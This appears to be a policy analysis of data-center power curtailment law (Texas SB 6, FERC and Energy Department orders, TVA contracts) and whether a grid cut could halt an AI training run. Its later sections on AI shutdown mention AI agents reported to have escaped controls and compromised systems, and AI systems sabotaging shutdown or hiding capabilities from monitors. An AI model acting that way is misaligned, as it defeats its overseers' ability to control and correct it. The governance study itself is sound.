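Governor Greg Abbott signed Senate Bill 6 in June 2025. It applies in the region run by ERCOT, which covers most of Texas. Its author, state senator Phil King, had said it "may become the model for the rest of the country", according to The Texas Tribune's *Bill that gives Texas increased oversight of largest energy users* (2025).

A Texas law makes it easier to include data centers in firm load shed. Utilities generally shed load by switching off the local lines that serve homes and shops, but large data centers often connect directly to the transmission system instead. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* requires each utility with customers at transmission voltage to have a protocol for curtailing them during firm load shed, and requires any necessary equipment to be in place before the customer connects. This applies to loads connected after December 31, 2025,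 except critical industrial customers and critical natural gas facilities. Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation* also interprets it as covering all other such loads, whatever their size. Whether it covers OpenAI's campus in Abilene probably depends on when each part of the campus connected.

The statute does not specify who operates the equipment. The utility could control a switch, as Idaho Power does, or send a signal that the customer's own systems must follow. The utility must confer with the customer "to the extent feasible" to coordinate the cut, and whether an AI lab has time to save a checkpoint could depend on that conversation. The law does not limit how much of the load the utility may shed or for how long, and it does not specify how to divide the cuts between data centers and other customers.

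ERCOT can act earlier against large customers that have their own generators. This power comes from connection standards for new or expanded sites with a total load above 75 MW, a threshold that the Public Utility Commission of Texas may lower. These customers must tell their utility about any backup generation that can serve at least half of the site's demand and cannot export to the grid. The utility passes this information to ERCOT, which must set a point, before or during an energy emergency alert, when it may warn these customers that an order could follow. Once ERCOT has used all its market services except those that steady the grid's frequency, it may direct the utility to make these customers either start their generators or curtail. The enacted text makes the switch to backup generation mandatory, although Utility Dive's summary at the signing placed it in a voluntary program.

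If the hypothetical 500 MW campus were in Texas and had 300 MW of generators, it could respond to such an order by starting them all, drawing 200 MW from the grid and keeping every machine running. With only 200 MW of generators, it would fall short of the 50% in the definition, and the order would apparently not apply to it. It would stay on full grid power for longer, but if the shortage got worse, firm load shed could cut off its entire grid supply, and the generators would cover only 40% of the site. A company building a campus for training, where an outage matters less than it does for a service with users waiting, might find that trade-off worthwhile.

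SB 6 does not authorize anyone to break an emissions limit, so a site whose air permit forbids it to run its engines at that moment would have to reduce its load rather than generate its own power.

Customers with demand of at least 75 MW can also sell reductions to ERCOT through a new voluntary service. ERCOT must give at least 24 hours' notice, and participants must keep their use down until the emergency alert ends or ERCOT can safely restore the load. The law excludes customers that already cut their use when wholesale prices rise, presumably so that ERCOT does not pay for reductions it would get anyway.

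### Power plants next to Texas data centers

SB 6 also applies when the owner of an existing power plant wants to start supplying a large new customer on the same site, even though that electricity never passes through the public grid. The owner must notify ERCOT, which has up to 120 days to study the effect on the grid after receiving the information it needs. The Public Utility Commission then has 60 days to approve the arrangement, reject it or attach conditions.

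Those conditions must preserve the plant's contribution in an emergency. For example, a 400 MW gas plant that has always sold to the grid might now want to sell all its power to a 400 MW data center next door. When ERCOT expects an emergency, it must be able to direct the plant to make at least 400 MW available to the grid again. The data center would then lose its supply unless it had another source. The commission can also require the data center to reduce its load during certain events.

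This rule goes further than a limit at the grid meter, because it can take away the on-site supply that would otherwise keep the machines running. But it has large gaps. It applies only to plants that ERCOT had registered as stand-alone generators by September 1, 2025, so it doesn't cover a new plant that a company builds for its own data center. If the commission misses its 60-day deadline, the law treats the arrangement as approved, presumably without conditions.

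Much of SB 6 depends on rules that the legislature left to the commission and ERCOT. The law firm McGuireWoods reports that the commission opened a project on June 30, 2025, to implement the law. The commission has to write the connection standards and decide whether 75 MW is low enough, while ERCOT sets the alert threshold for warning customers with generators. The statute's "reasonable notice" could mean ten minutes or ten hours. Customer-specific information that ERCOT obtains from utilities to check compliance is confidential.

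### Accepting cuts to connect early

Conditional grid service falls between a voluntary deal and a compulsory cut. It is a class of service based on the same trade as the newer agreements, in which the customer connects earlier in exchange for accepting cuts. The customer gets firm power up to the level the utility can promise in the worst hour of the year, and the grid operator may cut the rest. The hypothetical campus might get 400 MW of firm service and 100 MW of conditional service until a new line opens in 2031.

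The customer signs an agreement allowing these cuts, so strictly speaking they happen with its consent. AVA Data could have turned PowerFlex down and kept buying electricity from Lenoir City, but a company whose only alternative is to wait several years has much less freedom to refuse. Terms in a grid operator's tariff are also harder to negotiate than those in a special contract.

In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to start writing rules for connecting large customers and supplied 14 principles. According to EPRI's *Regulatory, Policy, and Technology Trends Digest* (2025), the seventh principle suggests that customers who accept curtailment or let the grid operator control their demand could connect faster because planners could account for them more easily. The twelfth would have large customers provide services that help keep the grid stable.

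Grid operators have gone about this differently:

- **PJM** has the framework that its board approved early in 2026, under which a data center brings its own generation or accepts early curtailment. In December 2025 FERC had also ordered PJM to adopt clear rules for customers located beside a power plant.
- **SPP**, the Southwest Power Pool, runs the grid in the central plains. FERC has approved its High Impact Large Load initiative, which creates new procedures for studying large customers together with generation close to them. Nearby generation should reduce the need for cuts, but the procedures concern how SPP studies a request more than how it curtails a customer.
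- **ERCOT** is outside FERC's authority in this area, and the main conditions come from SB 6. A new customer at transmission voltage cannot connect until the curtailment protocol and equipment are ready. It gets no earlier connection in return.

Conditional service also needs a remedy for customers that take more power than they are allowed. Most of the contracts in earlier sections rely on charges, but a tariff can be much stricter. In November 2025, Michigan regulators approved new terms for Consumers Energy's customers of 100 MW or more. According to EPRI, these include possible suspension of service if demand exceeds the contracted capacity by more than 1 MW, which is 0.2% for a 500 MW site. The limit applies to the customer's total contracted capacity, not to a temporary ceiling during a call, but a regulator could attach the same remedy to a call. The operator would then risk losing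 its whole supply instead of a known sum of money.

### FERC's orders to six grid operators

FERC responded to Wright with separate orders to the six grid operators it regulates, issued on June 18, 2026, rather than a single national rule. It preliminarily found that their existing tariffs appear unjust and unreasonable because they do not deal adequately with large customers, as Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* explains. Each grid operator had 60 days, until mid-August, to defend its rules or propose new ones. A case could pause for up to 90 days while the grid operator prepared its reforms, according to Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026).

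The orders cover five subjects, including how grid operators study requests and how they divide transmission costs. The most important for curtailment is the development of new transmission services for flexible large customers. FERC rejected a uniform solution, so the notice, depth and length of any cut will depend on what each region proposes and FERC accepts. FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, said that the orders direct the markets to protect existing deals. A data center that already has firm service may therefore never have to switch to conditional service.

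Steptoe's *Accelerating Grid Access for Large Loads* points out that FERC's regional approach let it avoid deciding whether it has jurisdiction over every large customer's direct connection to the transmission system. FERC took no action outside the six regions, so TVA and Georgia Power are not covered (Bracewell, 2026). States keep authority over retail electricity sales and decisions about where to build, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026).

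Tri-State, which supplies power to 40 member cooperatives in Colorado, Nebraska, New Mexico and Wyoming, proposed special terms for very large customers, mainly data centers, in its members' territories. EPRI reports that FERC rejected the proposal in October 2025 because it set conditions on retail sales, which only states may regulate. Tri-State argued that FERC had already approved its demand-response program, but FERC replied that the program only set technical requirements for resources to earn incentives. FERC would probably find it just as hard to make a data center accept cuts as a condition of buying power at retail, whereas a state can do so more easily.

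### A new federal law on what states may require

Congress has since addressed the states' side of the problem. President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on December 3, 2026 (The White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law*, 2026). The act began as a Senate bill to speed up permits for energy projects, sponsored by two Democrats and two Republicans. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 on November 19 (Edwards, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, 2026), and the House passed it at the start of December (CBS News, *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump*, 2026).

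Harder (2026), in *Data centers face a sweeping new power regime*, reported that the bill, as its sponsors unveiled it, would let states treat data centers less favorably than other large industrial customers and make them compete for access to electricity. States could also require them to secure new power supplies or accept limits on their electricity use. In early November, Geman described these limits as ones states could impose at times as a condition of grid service. Both accounts predate the votes in Congress, and Harder noted that companies and lawmakers still had time to push for changes, so the wording that Trump signed may differ.

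Even the version that Harder described would not by itself cut anyone's power, but it would matter legally. Under utility law, similar customers should generally get similar treatment, so a data center that had to accept limits could complain that a steel mill of the same size did not. One technology industry official told Harder anonymously that some provisions amounted to an "unprecedented level of discriminatory treatment" of a single industry. Explicit permission from Congress would make that complaint harder to win. But each state would still have to write its own rule and decide on what grounds power could be cut, by how much and for how long. These rules could range from voluntary programs like Virginia's to compulsory cuts like those in Texas.

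Most of the data-center provisions concern money. Under the bill as unveiled, new data centers of at least 20 MW would pay the additional costs they impose across the power system. The office of Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the sponsors, cited an estimate that data centers would contribute about $55 billion to transmission over ten years, roughly $35 billion more than under current policy. Paying these costs might make operators more willing to accept cuts, since a company that must pay for every line its peak demand requires would save more by lowering that peak. But the same anonymous official warned that tougher terms could encourage developers to build power systems completely off the grid, where a utility could not cut their power.

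A separate Senate bill, the Energy Cost Fairness and Reliability Act, would create a federal requirement for large data centers to use less power when the grid is under stress. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026) announced the bill in May.

### The Energy Department's emergency orders

The federal government has had its own emergency power since 1935, when Congress added section 202(c) to the Federal Power Act. Congress transferred the power to the Secretary of Energy in 1977. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* describes it as broad discretion to require almost any temporary change in how the electricity system operates. The Secretary must first determine that an emergency exists, such as a sudden increase in demand or a shortage of electricity or of the facilities to produce or carry it. He may then require whatever "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission"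 he judges will best meet the emergency and serve the public interest.

Wright applied this power to data centers in January 2026, during Winter Storm Fern. On January 22 he wrote to grid operators about using customers' backup generators to prevent blackouts. The Department of Energy estimated that more than 35 GW of backup generation was available nationwide and unused. On January 24 the department issued an order for ERCOT, and on January 26 it issued orders for PJM and Duke Energy. It issued more for PJM when hot weather arrived. The table lists five of the orders.

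| Order | Area | Issued in 2026 | Expired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 202-26-01 | ERCOT | January 24 | January 27 |
| 202-26-06 | PJM | January 26 | January 31 |
| 202-26-07 | Duke Energy in the Carolinas | January 26 | January 30 |
| 202-26-23 | PJM | May 18 | May 20 |
| 202-26-33A | PJM | July 3 | July 7 |

Each of the five orders followed a request from the grid operator or utility. The last one extended an order that PJM had sought on June 27 and ran a day longer than PJM had asked. Backup generators did run under three similar emergency orders for Florida in February, according to the American Public Power Association (2026). On July 2, conditions during the evening peak "nearly compelled" PJM to use its authority, according to the Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026).

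The July order allowed PJM to direct backup generation at data centers and other large sites to operate as a last resort, either just before a third-level alert or during one. This included batteries and equipment that wasn't synchronized with the grid. Sites had to comply once PJM gave the direction, though the order itself set no penalty for refusing. It exempted backup generation that serves critical needs, such as hospitals, 911 call centers, water treatment and defense. PJM had a day to send the department a list of the generators it used. Sites had to follow pollution monitoring and reporting rules as far as the emergency allowed. Wittenberg (2026), in *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators*, described the January orders as putting reliability ahead of air-pollution rules.

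Headlines made the orders sound more severe than they were. E&E News' *DOE allows PJM to curtail data center power to prevent blackouts* is accurate in that the sites would have drawn less power from the grid. But PJM asked to make data centers with backup generation "rely on power generated by those facilities", which would have left the computers running. SB 6 lets a customer choose between generating and curtailing, whereas the July order mentions only generating. On a literal reading, a data center that paused its training and left its diesel engines off would breach the order, even though the grid would benefit just as much.

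### Whether the department could order a cut in consumption

The wording of section 202(c) suggests that it does not allow orders requiring a customer to use less electricity, because it lists generation, delivery, interchange and transmission but not consumption. The department's regulation, in a copy that PJM (2024) circulated, applies the section to any entity that owns or operates generation, transmission or distribution facilities. A data center with diesel engines arguably fits that definition, which would explain how the 2026 orders could apply to it, though as the owner of a generator and not as a consumer.

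The best argument that the Secretary could cut a data center's power depends on the word "delivery". The Secretary could order a utility, rather than its customer, to deliver scarce power to homes and hospitals first. A data center that was last in line would then lose its supply without being ordered to consume less. The Congressional Research Service's phrase about almost any change to the system is broad enough to allow this reading. But a power to require deliveries is an awkward basis for stopping one, and the argument would be weaker the more an order singled out a particular customer.

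Section 202(c) probably does not let the department tell a data center to use less electricity. The orders to run backup generators did not settle this, because the department had no need to ask for cuts in consumption. Grid operators can already shed load under EOP-011-4, and the orders present backup generators as another way to avoid doing so. It is unclear whether the department could get a similar result through the utility. In either case, the Secretary would first have to determine that an emergency exists. The 2026 orders cite shortages, rising demand and "other causes". The last phrase is vague, but the department used it alongside evidence of a strained grid.

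### What each rule permits

| Rule | Permitted reason | Depth | Duration | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas firm load shed | A shortage so severe that utilities must disconnect firm customers | No limit in the statute | No limit in the statute | The utility, after conferring with the customer if feasible |
| Texas order to customers with backup generation | ERCOT has used up its market services | Not fixed in the statute | Not fixed in the statute | ERCOT directs the utility, which requires the customer to generate or curtail |
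| Texas conditions on supply from an existing power plant | An expected emergency, or events the commission names | At least the capacity the plant offered the grid before | Set by the conditions, with a review at least every five years if they have no end date | ERCOT directs the plant, and the commission may require the customer to cut |
| Conditional service | A shortage of generation or transmission | Set by the tariff or agreement | Set by the tariff or agreement | The grid operator or utility |
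| State limits under the new federal law, as its sponsors first proposed it | Left to each state | Left to each state | Left to each state | State regulators set the limit |
| Section 202(c) orders on backup generation | An emergency that the Secretary declares | Whatever the site's backup equipment can supply | A few days in the five orders above | The grid operator directs the site to run its equipment |

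The powers in Texas and under section 202(c) are meant to keep the grid reliable, and conditional service lets customers connect without endangering it. The new federal law also covers who pays. None of these rules mentions a particular computation, type of AI model or developer.

Some of these rules consider what a customer's electricity is for. SB 6 exempts critical industrial customers and gas facilities from its load-shedding protocol, and the federal orders exempt hospitals and emergency services. These exemptions depend on how much harm a facility's loss of power would cause. A data center that ran a city's 911 system might qualify for one, but a campus that only trained models probably would not, because losing power for a few hours would do less damage there.

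## Could a call under these agreements stop a training run?

Suppose a government official comes to believe that a model now in training is too dangerous to finish, and the only agreement that lets anyone outside the company interfere is the one for its electricity. That agreement is a stop lever only if six premises are true:

1. Someone outside the company can call a cut.
2. The caller may do so because of the model in training.
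3. The cut is deep enough to reach the training run.
4. The operator cannot refuse, or pay to keep running.
5. With less power from the grid, the site does less computing.
6. The cut can go on indefinitely.

If all six premises hold for the same caller under the same agreement, an outsider can halt a chosen computation and keep it halted. AVA Data's promise to cut almost everything doesn't help an outsider stop a model being trained in Fort Wayne, where Google promised to cut very little. Five of the premises are each true of some existing arrangement, but no agreement with public terms satisfies the premise about reasons.

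### A 1,000 MW campus

A hypothetical campus draws 1,000 MW. A training run that needs 90 days uses 600 MW, and inference and smaller jobs use the other 400 MW. The campus has no generators or batteries, and its operator obeys every call but protects the run where it can.

| What the agreement allows | Least the run must give up during a call | Longest delay to the run |
|---|---|---|
| A 200 MW cut | Nothing | None |
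| A 500 MW cut, for 175 hours a year | 100 MW | About a day |
| A cut to almost nothing, for 96 hours a year | All 600 MW | Four days |
| A cut to almost nothing in emergencies, with no time limit | All 600 MW | As long as the emergency lasts |

The operator meets a 200 MW call by shedding half of its other work, which leaves the run unaffected. It could meet any cut up to 400 MW the same way, including the 31% that OpenAI has promised in Georgia. A 500 MW cut, roughly the minimum that Walsh and colleagues suggest for a flexible customer, would also take a sixth of the run's power and slow the training of a typical dense model by about 13%. Even if all 175 hours of cuts fell within the 90 days, the run would finish only a day late.

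The third case uses the capacity terms that AVA Data accepted from TVA. The 96 hours are 4.4% of a 90-day run, but the limit resets each October 1, so a run that straddled that date could lose 192 hours, or eight days. Saving a checkpoint and restarting would add 12 hours over 24 four-hour calls if it took half an hour each time.

TVA's form lets a customer sell more than 96 hours, but TVA can make only one capacity call a day, lasting at most four hours. Even if a 90-day run lost four hours every day, it would still finish in 108 days.

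Only the unlimited emergency clause could keep the run stopped for months, and only if, for that whole time, the caller had a reliability reason and the campus had no substitute for grid power.

### Who can call, and how deep

Utilities and grid operators can call cuts. But they have no responsibility for AI safety, and the official in the example would have to persuade one of them to act.

Power contracts have long allowed cuts deep enough to reach a training run. *Mobil Oil Corporation v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (N.D. Ala. 1974) describes a contract that, from late 1969, gave an industrial plant 47,100 kW from TVA, of which 34,000 kW (72%) was interruptible. On the same terms, the hypothetical campus would have to shed about 720 MW, and the run would lose at least 320 MW. Hardiman reported a plan for xAI in Memphis to curtail all the way to zero. MLGW's *xAI Update* (2025) confirms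 that xAI, TVA and the city utility signed an agreement requiring xAI to curtail when demand is high, but it does not specify how much.

Google and OpenAI have accepted shallower cuts, and companies that can choose will presumably keep bargaining for them. On the invented campus, a cut deep enough to be sure of halting the run would also shut down the other 400 MW, some of which a hospital or a bank might be using.

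### Calls made on a pretext

The public terms tie calls to the state of the grid or its costs. A utility that openly called a cut to stop a model's training would be acting outside its contract, so it would have to cite the grid as a pretext. TVA's contract seems the most open to this, because TVA decides "in its sole judgment" whether a cut is necessary or appropriate.

American courts generally don't take such words at face value, because they read into contracts an implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, which limits how one side may use its discretion against the other. Lexplug's *Tymshare, Inc. v. William J. Covell* summarizes a well-known example, in which an employer kept the right to change sales quotas within its "sole discretion". The court agreed that this discretion was broad but rejected the idea that the employer could act "for any reason whatsoever, no matter how arbitrary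 or unreasonable". A practice note, LexisNexis' *The Implied Covenant of Good Faith and Fair Dealing*, likewise warns that sole discretion will not always protect a party that ends a contract.

Colorado's version of the rule closely fits a power call, which sets both a quantity and a time. According to vLex's *Chapter 8*, the duty applies when one side has discretion over terms such as quantity, price or time. According to Lexplug's *Amoco Oil Co. v. Ervin*, the state's supreme court found that an oil company breached the duty by using its discretion over rent to charge dealers twice for the same asset, contrary to their reasonable expectations. A data center that signed up to help the grid could argue that it never expected to be stopped over the content of its research.

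However, the covenant cannot add new terms to a contract, as Spencer Fane's *Colorado Court of Appeals Reinforces Value of Contractual Clarity* explains, and it matters only where the contract leaves something to a party's discretion. Bad faith is also harder to show when the contract allows decisions on broad grounds. Lexplug's *Richards v. Direct Energy Servs., LLC* describes a contract that let an electricity supplier set rates according to "business and market conditions". A federal appeals court found no breach when the supplier considered its profit margins and competitors' prices. California lets parties contract around the covenant, but Daily Journal's *Drafting around good faith* notes that courts there demand very specific wording. The words "sole judgment", attached to a stated purpose, are probably not specific enough.

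TVA's two kinds of interruption have different limits, which protects the customer from calls made on a pretext. A pretext for a capacity call would be hard to disprove, but the hours for those calls are limited. Emergency calls are unlimited but need a reliability reason, which would be harder to invent.

A more realistic abuse would begin with a real shortage. Suppose TVA needs 600 MW on a hot afternoon and could get it from several factories or from one AI campus, and it picks the campus because somebody in Washington dislikes the model. The contract apparently lets TVA interrupt one site alone. Under Canadian law, which is only a comparison here, the test is whether a party used its discretion for a purpose connected to the reason it has that discretion. Blakes' *Supreme Court of Canada Recognizes Duty of Good Faith* adds that this is not an invitation to scrutinize the party's motives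 for choosing one option over another. An American judge who took the same view might well let the call stand, though the call would pause the run only for the afternoon.

A customer that suspected that an emergency was a pretext could sue and ask the court to make TVA produce records of its reserves and its calls to other customers. Winning might not bring in much money, because TVA's contract with AVA Data rules out consequential and punitive damages for an interruption under any legal theory, and lost training time would probably count as a consequential loss. The customer could still ask the court to order TVA to end the interruption. A false emergency might therefore pause a training run for some days before a judge stepped in. To pause it for 90 days, TVA would have to defend a claim of shortage that its own operating data contradicted.

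### Whether TVA differs from a private utility

Federal ownership does not free TVA from the duty of good faith. TVA itself has relied on that duty against the Department of Energy. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims held that the department had breached its obligation to act in good faith on schedules that TVA submitted for removing spent nuclear fuel. The contract's terms limit the duty for federal bodies too. Electrical Contractor's *Good Faith, Fair Dealing and Utility Companies* describes a contractor who wanted the Army Corps of Engineers to help it negotiate with local utilities. A board rejected the claim because nothing in the contract required the Corps to intervene.

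Industrial customers have also taken TVA to court over power contracts. In *The Carborundum Company v. The Tennessee Valley Authority* (Wilson, 1981), a customer that had stopped using its service asked the court to declare a minimum charge unenforceable.

TVA differs from Georgia Power mainly in who else can review its conduct. A Georgia Power customer can complain to a state commission. But in *TVA v Energy Regulatory Commission of KY*, a federal court sided with TVA's distributors, who wanted to stop Kentucky's regulator from regulating their rates. The court cited the law that lets TVA's board put the terms and conditions it chooses into contracts to sell power.

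But people can challenge TVA under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. In the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Complaint*, conservation groups used the Act to challenge TVA's long-term contracts with local power companies. S&P Global reported that the judge let the case proceed but thought TVA might prevail. It is unclear whether a single telephone call for a cut would count as a decision that a court could review under the Act.

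A president can also influence TVA more easily than a private company, because the president appoints TVA's board. But TVA is federally owned, so the Constitution restrains it directly, and a developer it singled out could raise constitutional claims that would usually fail against a private utility.

### Refusing, replacing and outlasting a cut

The operator can refuse a call and pay the penalty unless someone else controls the switch. On the earlier figures, a lab that valued its training run at three times the rental price of its chips would lose less by ignoring any PJM call than by complying, if it was willing to risk its future grid connections.

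An operator that obeys a call may still be able to keep the run going on its own power. The MLGW update, for example, describes xAI's obligation as curtailing electricity "from the grid". Running the hypothetical 600 MW job for a day takes 14,400 MWh. Even the 720 Megapack batteries counted at xAI's Memphis hub would power it for less than five hours. Diesel generators could keep it running, but they would require about 230 engines of Northern Virginia's average size and a million gallons of fuel a day. The fuel would cost about $4 million a day and the computing would be worth about $19 million, so the lab would gladly pay. The difficulty would be delivering more than 100 tanker loads every day for weeks. A site with its own gas turbines and a pipeline would not have that problem.

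The last premise, that the cut can go on indefinitely, is true under the written rules for TVA's emergency clause and for firm load shed in Texas. But most grid emergencies end when the weather changes or a power plant returns to service. A lab whose run was paused for two weeks can then resume it, if it has not already done so on another grid, and finish the same model two weeks late.

A short pause could still plausibly matter. If a run seemed dangerous, even a few days might give a court or a government time to act with proper authority. An emergency call could provide that time at a site with almost no protected demand and no backup, but only by coincidence, because the caller would need a real grid emergency in the same week.

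### The Texas "kill switch"

People have used the phrase "kill switch" for the curtailment rules in Texas Senate Bill 6. Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* called the power to disconnect large users remotely a "so-called" kill switch. The law firm Pillsbury wrote of an "ERCOT-controlled 'kill switch'" for data centers beside existing power plants. Data Center Frontier's *Texas Senate Bill 6* reports that some in the industry call the whole law the "Kill Switch Bill", but plays down the name because customers get notice and the law has exceptions.

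Representative Ken King, who sponsored the bill in the Texas House, wanted to encourage large users to keep their operations running fully on backup power during a shortage, Government Technology reports. The rule for sites next to existing power plants also lets the customer switch to backup power instead of scaling back, according to ERCOT's *Trending Topic Grid Reliability Data Centers Net Metering Arrangements* (2026). By May 2026, Texas regulators had approved two arrangements for such sites, one between a 265 MW data center and a wind farm of almost the same capacity.

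The name fits the grid connection, which a utility can cut off completely in the worst shortages, but not the computing at a data center with enough generators to keep it running.

### Plans to halt AI by cutting power

Writers on AI governance have considered how to stop dangerous computation, mostly by controlling chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) compares five plans for halting or restricting AI. One would stop production of new AI chips, another would build usage limits into the chips, and another relies on states threatening to sabotage each other's projects. The measures the paper lists include tracking chips, inspecting data centers and fitting chips with kill switches, but not demand response.

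In an appendix on emergencies, Barnett and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward to shut down an AI system that is still confined to data centers. For the harder case of a system that has spread to personal computers, they suggest research into shutting down parts of the electrical grid, as well as into electromagnetic weapons and cyberweapons. Demand response would be useless against such a system, because it covers large customers that have signed up, and the system would be spread across millions of homes.

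*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes unplugging a data center from both its main and backup power supplies. But that requires people with physical access to the site and authority over it, rather than a utility's right to call for a cut in power use.

Two proposals in the UK Parliament would create emergency shutdown powers. Labour MP Alex Sobel told colleagues that Britain has "no big red button" for a dangerous data center, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). UK Parliament's *Alex Sobel's amendment* (2026) would allow regulations letting a minister order data centers or AI systems shut down in an emergency that posed a catastrophic risk. The Commons had not considered it by June 3, 2026. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that Lord Clement-Jones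 proposed similar powers in the House of Lords.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their own systems. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so after a serious incident. A Washington Examiner opinion article, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), opposed the idea within a week of the bill's introduction.

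Both texts apply more clearly to models already in use than to models still in training. Lieu's bill covers companies that make a system available to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. It would not seem to cover an unreleased model, although the Secretary could update the definitions. Sobel's clause defines an emergency as one involving an AI system that many people or essential services can already use, although he said the clause would cover the development of superintelligent AI. After such an emergency, a minister could stop a training run by closing the building, but the run alone would not seem to justify closing it.

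AI companies are building their own shutdown tools. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI overhauled its response system after AI agents escaped their intended controls and compromised systems at the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Axios also points out that strong AI systems have no single off switch because they run across many computers.

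None of these plans, bills or company measures relies on demand response. In informal writing about AI safety, some people have suggested requiring AI data centers to join mandatory emergency demand response as one partial safeguard among several. They offer it as something to study and have not worked out who would order a cut or on what evidence.

### What an agreement would have to say

Before a curtailment agreement could be used to stop a training run for safety reasons, its drafters would have to add a safety trigger. Lieu's bill has usable examples, such as a system that sabotages an instruction to shut down or conceals a capability from the people monitoring it. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, but a clause for training runs would need to count test results, because testing is where a developer is most likely to see trouble before release. The clause would also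 need a condition for restarting, since a grid call ends when the power shortage does. Sobel's amendment would require operators to report the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening.

To stop a training run, the clause would have to cover all the power the run could use, including any the operator could free by dropping other jobs. On the invented campus, it would have to limit the computers to almost no power, while leaving enough for fire safety, security and the storage that holds the checkpoint. A narrower clause could cover only the buildings used for training, but it would have to forbid the lab from moving the run to another building or another company's chips.

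The agreement would also have to forbid the data center from replacing grid power with power from generators or batteries. The limit would apply to all power reaching the computers, so the meter would sit between them and every generator and battery.

Someone would then have to verify which jobs had stopped. The operator's scheduling software could supply job records, but a lab that wanted to cheat might alter them, so inspectors would need to compare the records with readings from the chips. Lieu's bill provides for audits, remote data and on-site inspection. Sobel's would require regular exercises, which could show in advance whether the equipment worked.

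Finally, the agreement would have to name an authority able to judge a model and answer for the decision. Lieu's bill names the Secretary of Homeland Security, who must consult other agencies and report to Congress. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, which would not delay the order, and could go to a federal appeals court. These safeguards matter because a developer's rivals and political opponents would be tempted to misuse a power to stop its work.

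The authority would need more than a fine to enforce its order. Under the bill, the maximum penalty for defying an order is $20 million a day, and the computing in the hypothetical run is worth about $19 million a day. A lab that put a higher value on the finished model might pay and keep training, unless the government went to court to stop it. Sobel's amendment would allow regulations letting the minister close the premises or turn off the systems.

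Utilities have little reason to ask for such clauses, and AI companies would want far more than a bill credit to accept them. Legislators could instead impose them or make them a condition of connecting to the grid. The utility might then have little to do. TVA's contract already lists administrative orders among the causes beyond TVA's control, so TVA could cut the supply on a lawful order without falsely declaring a grid emergency.
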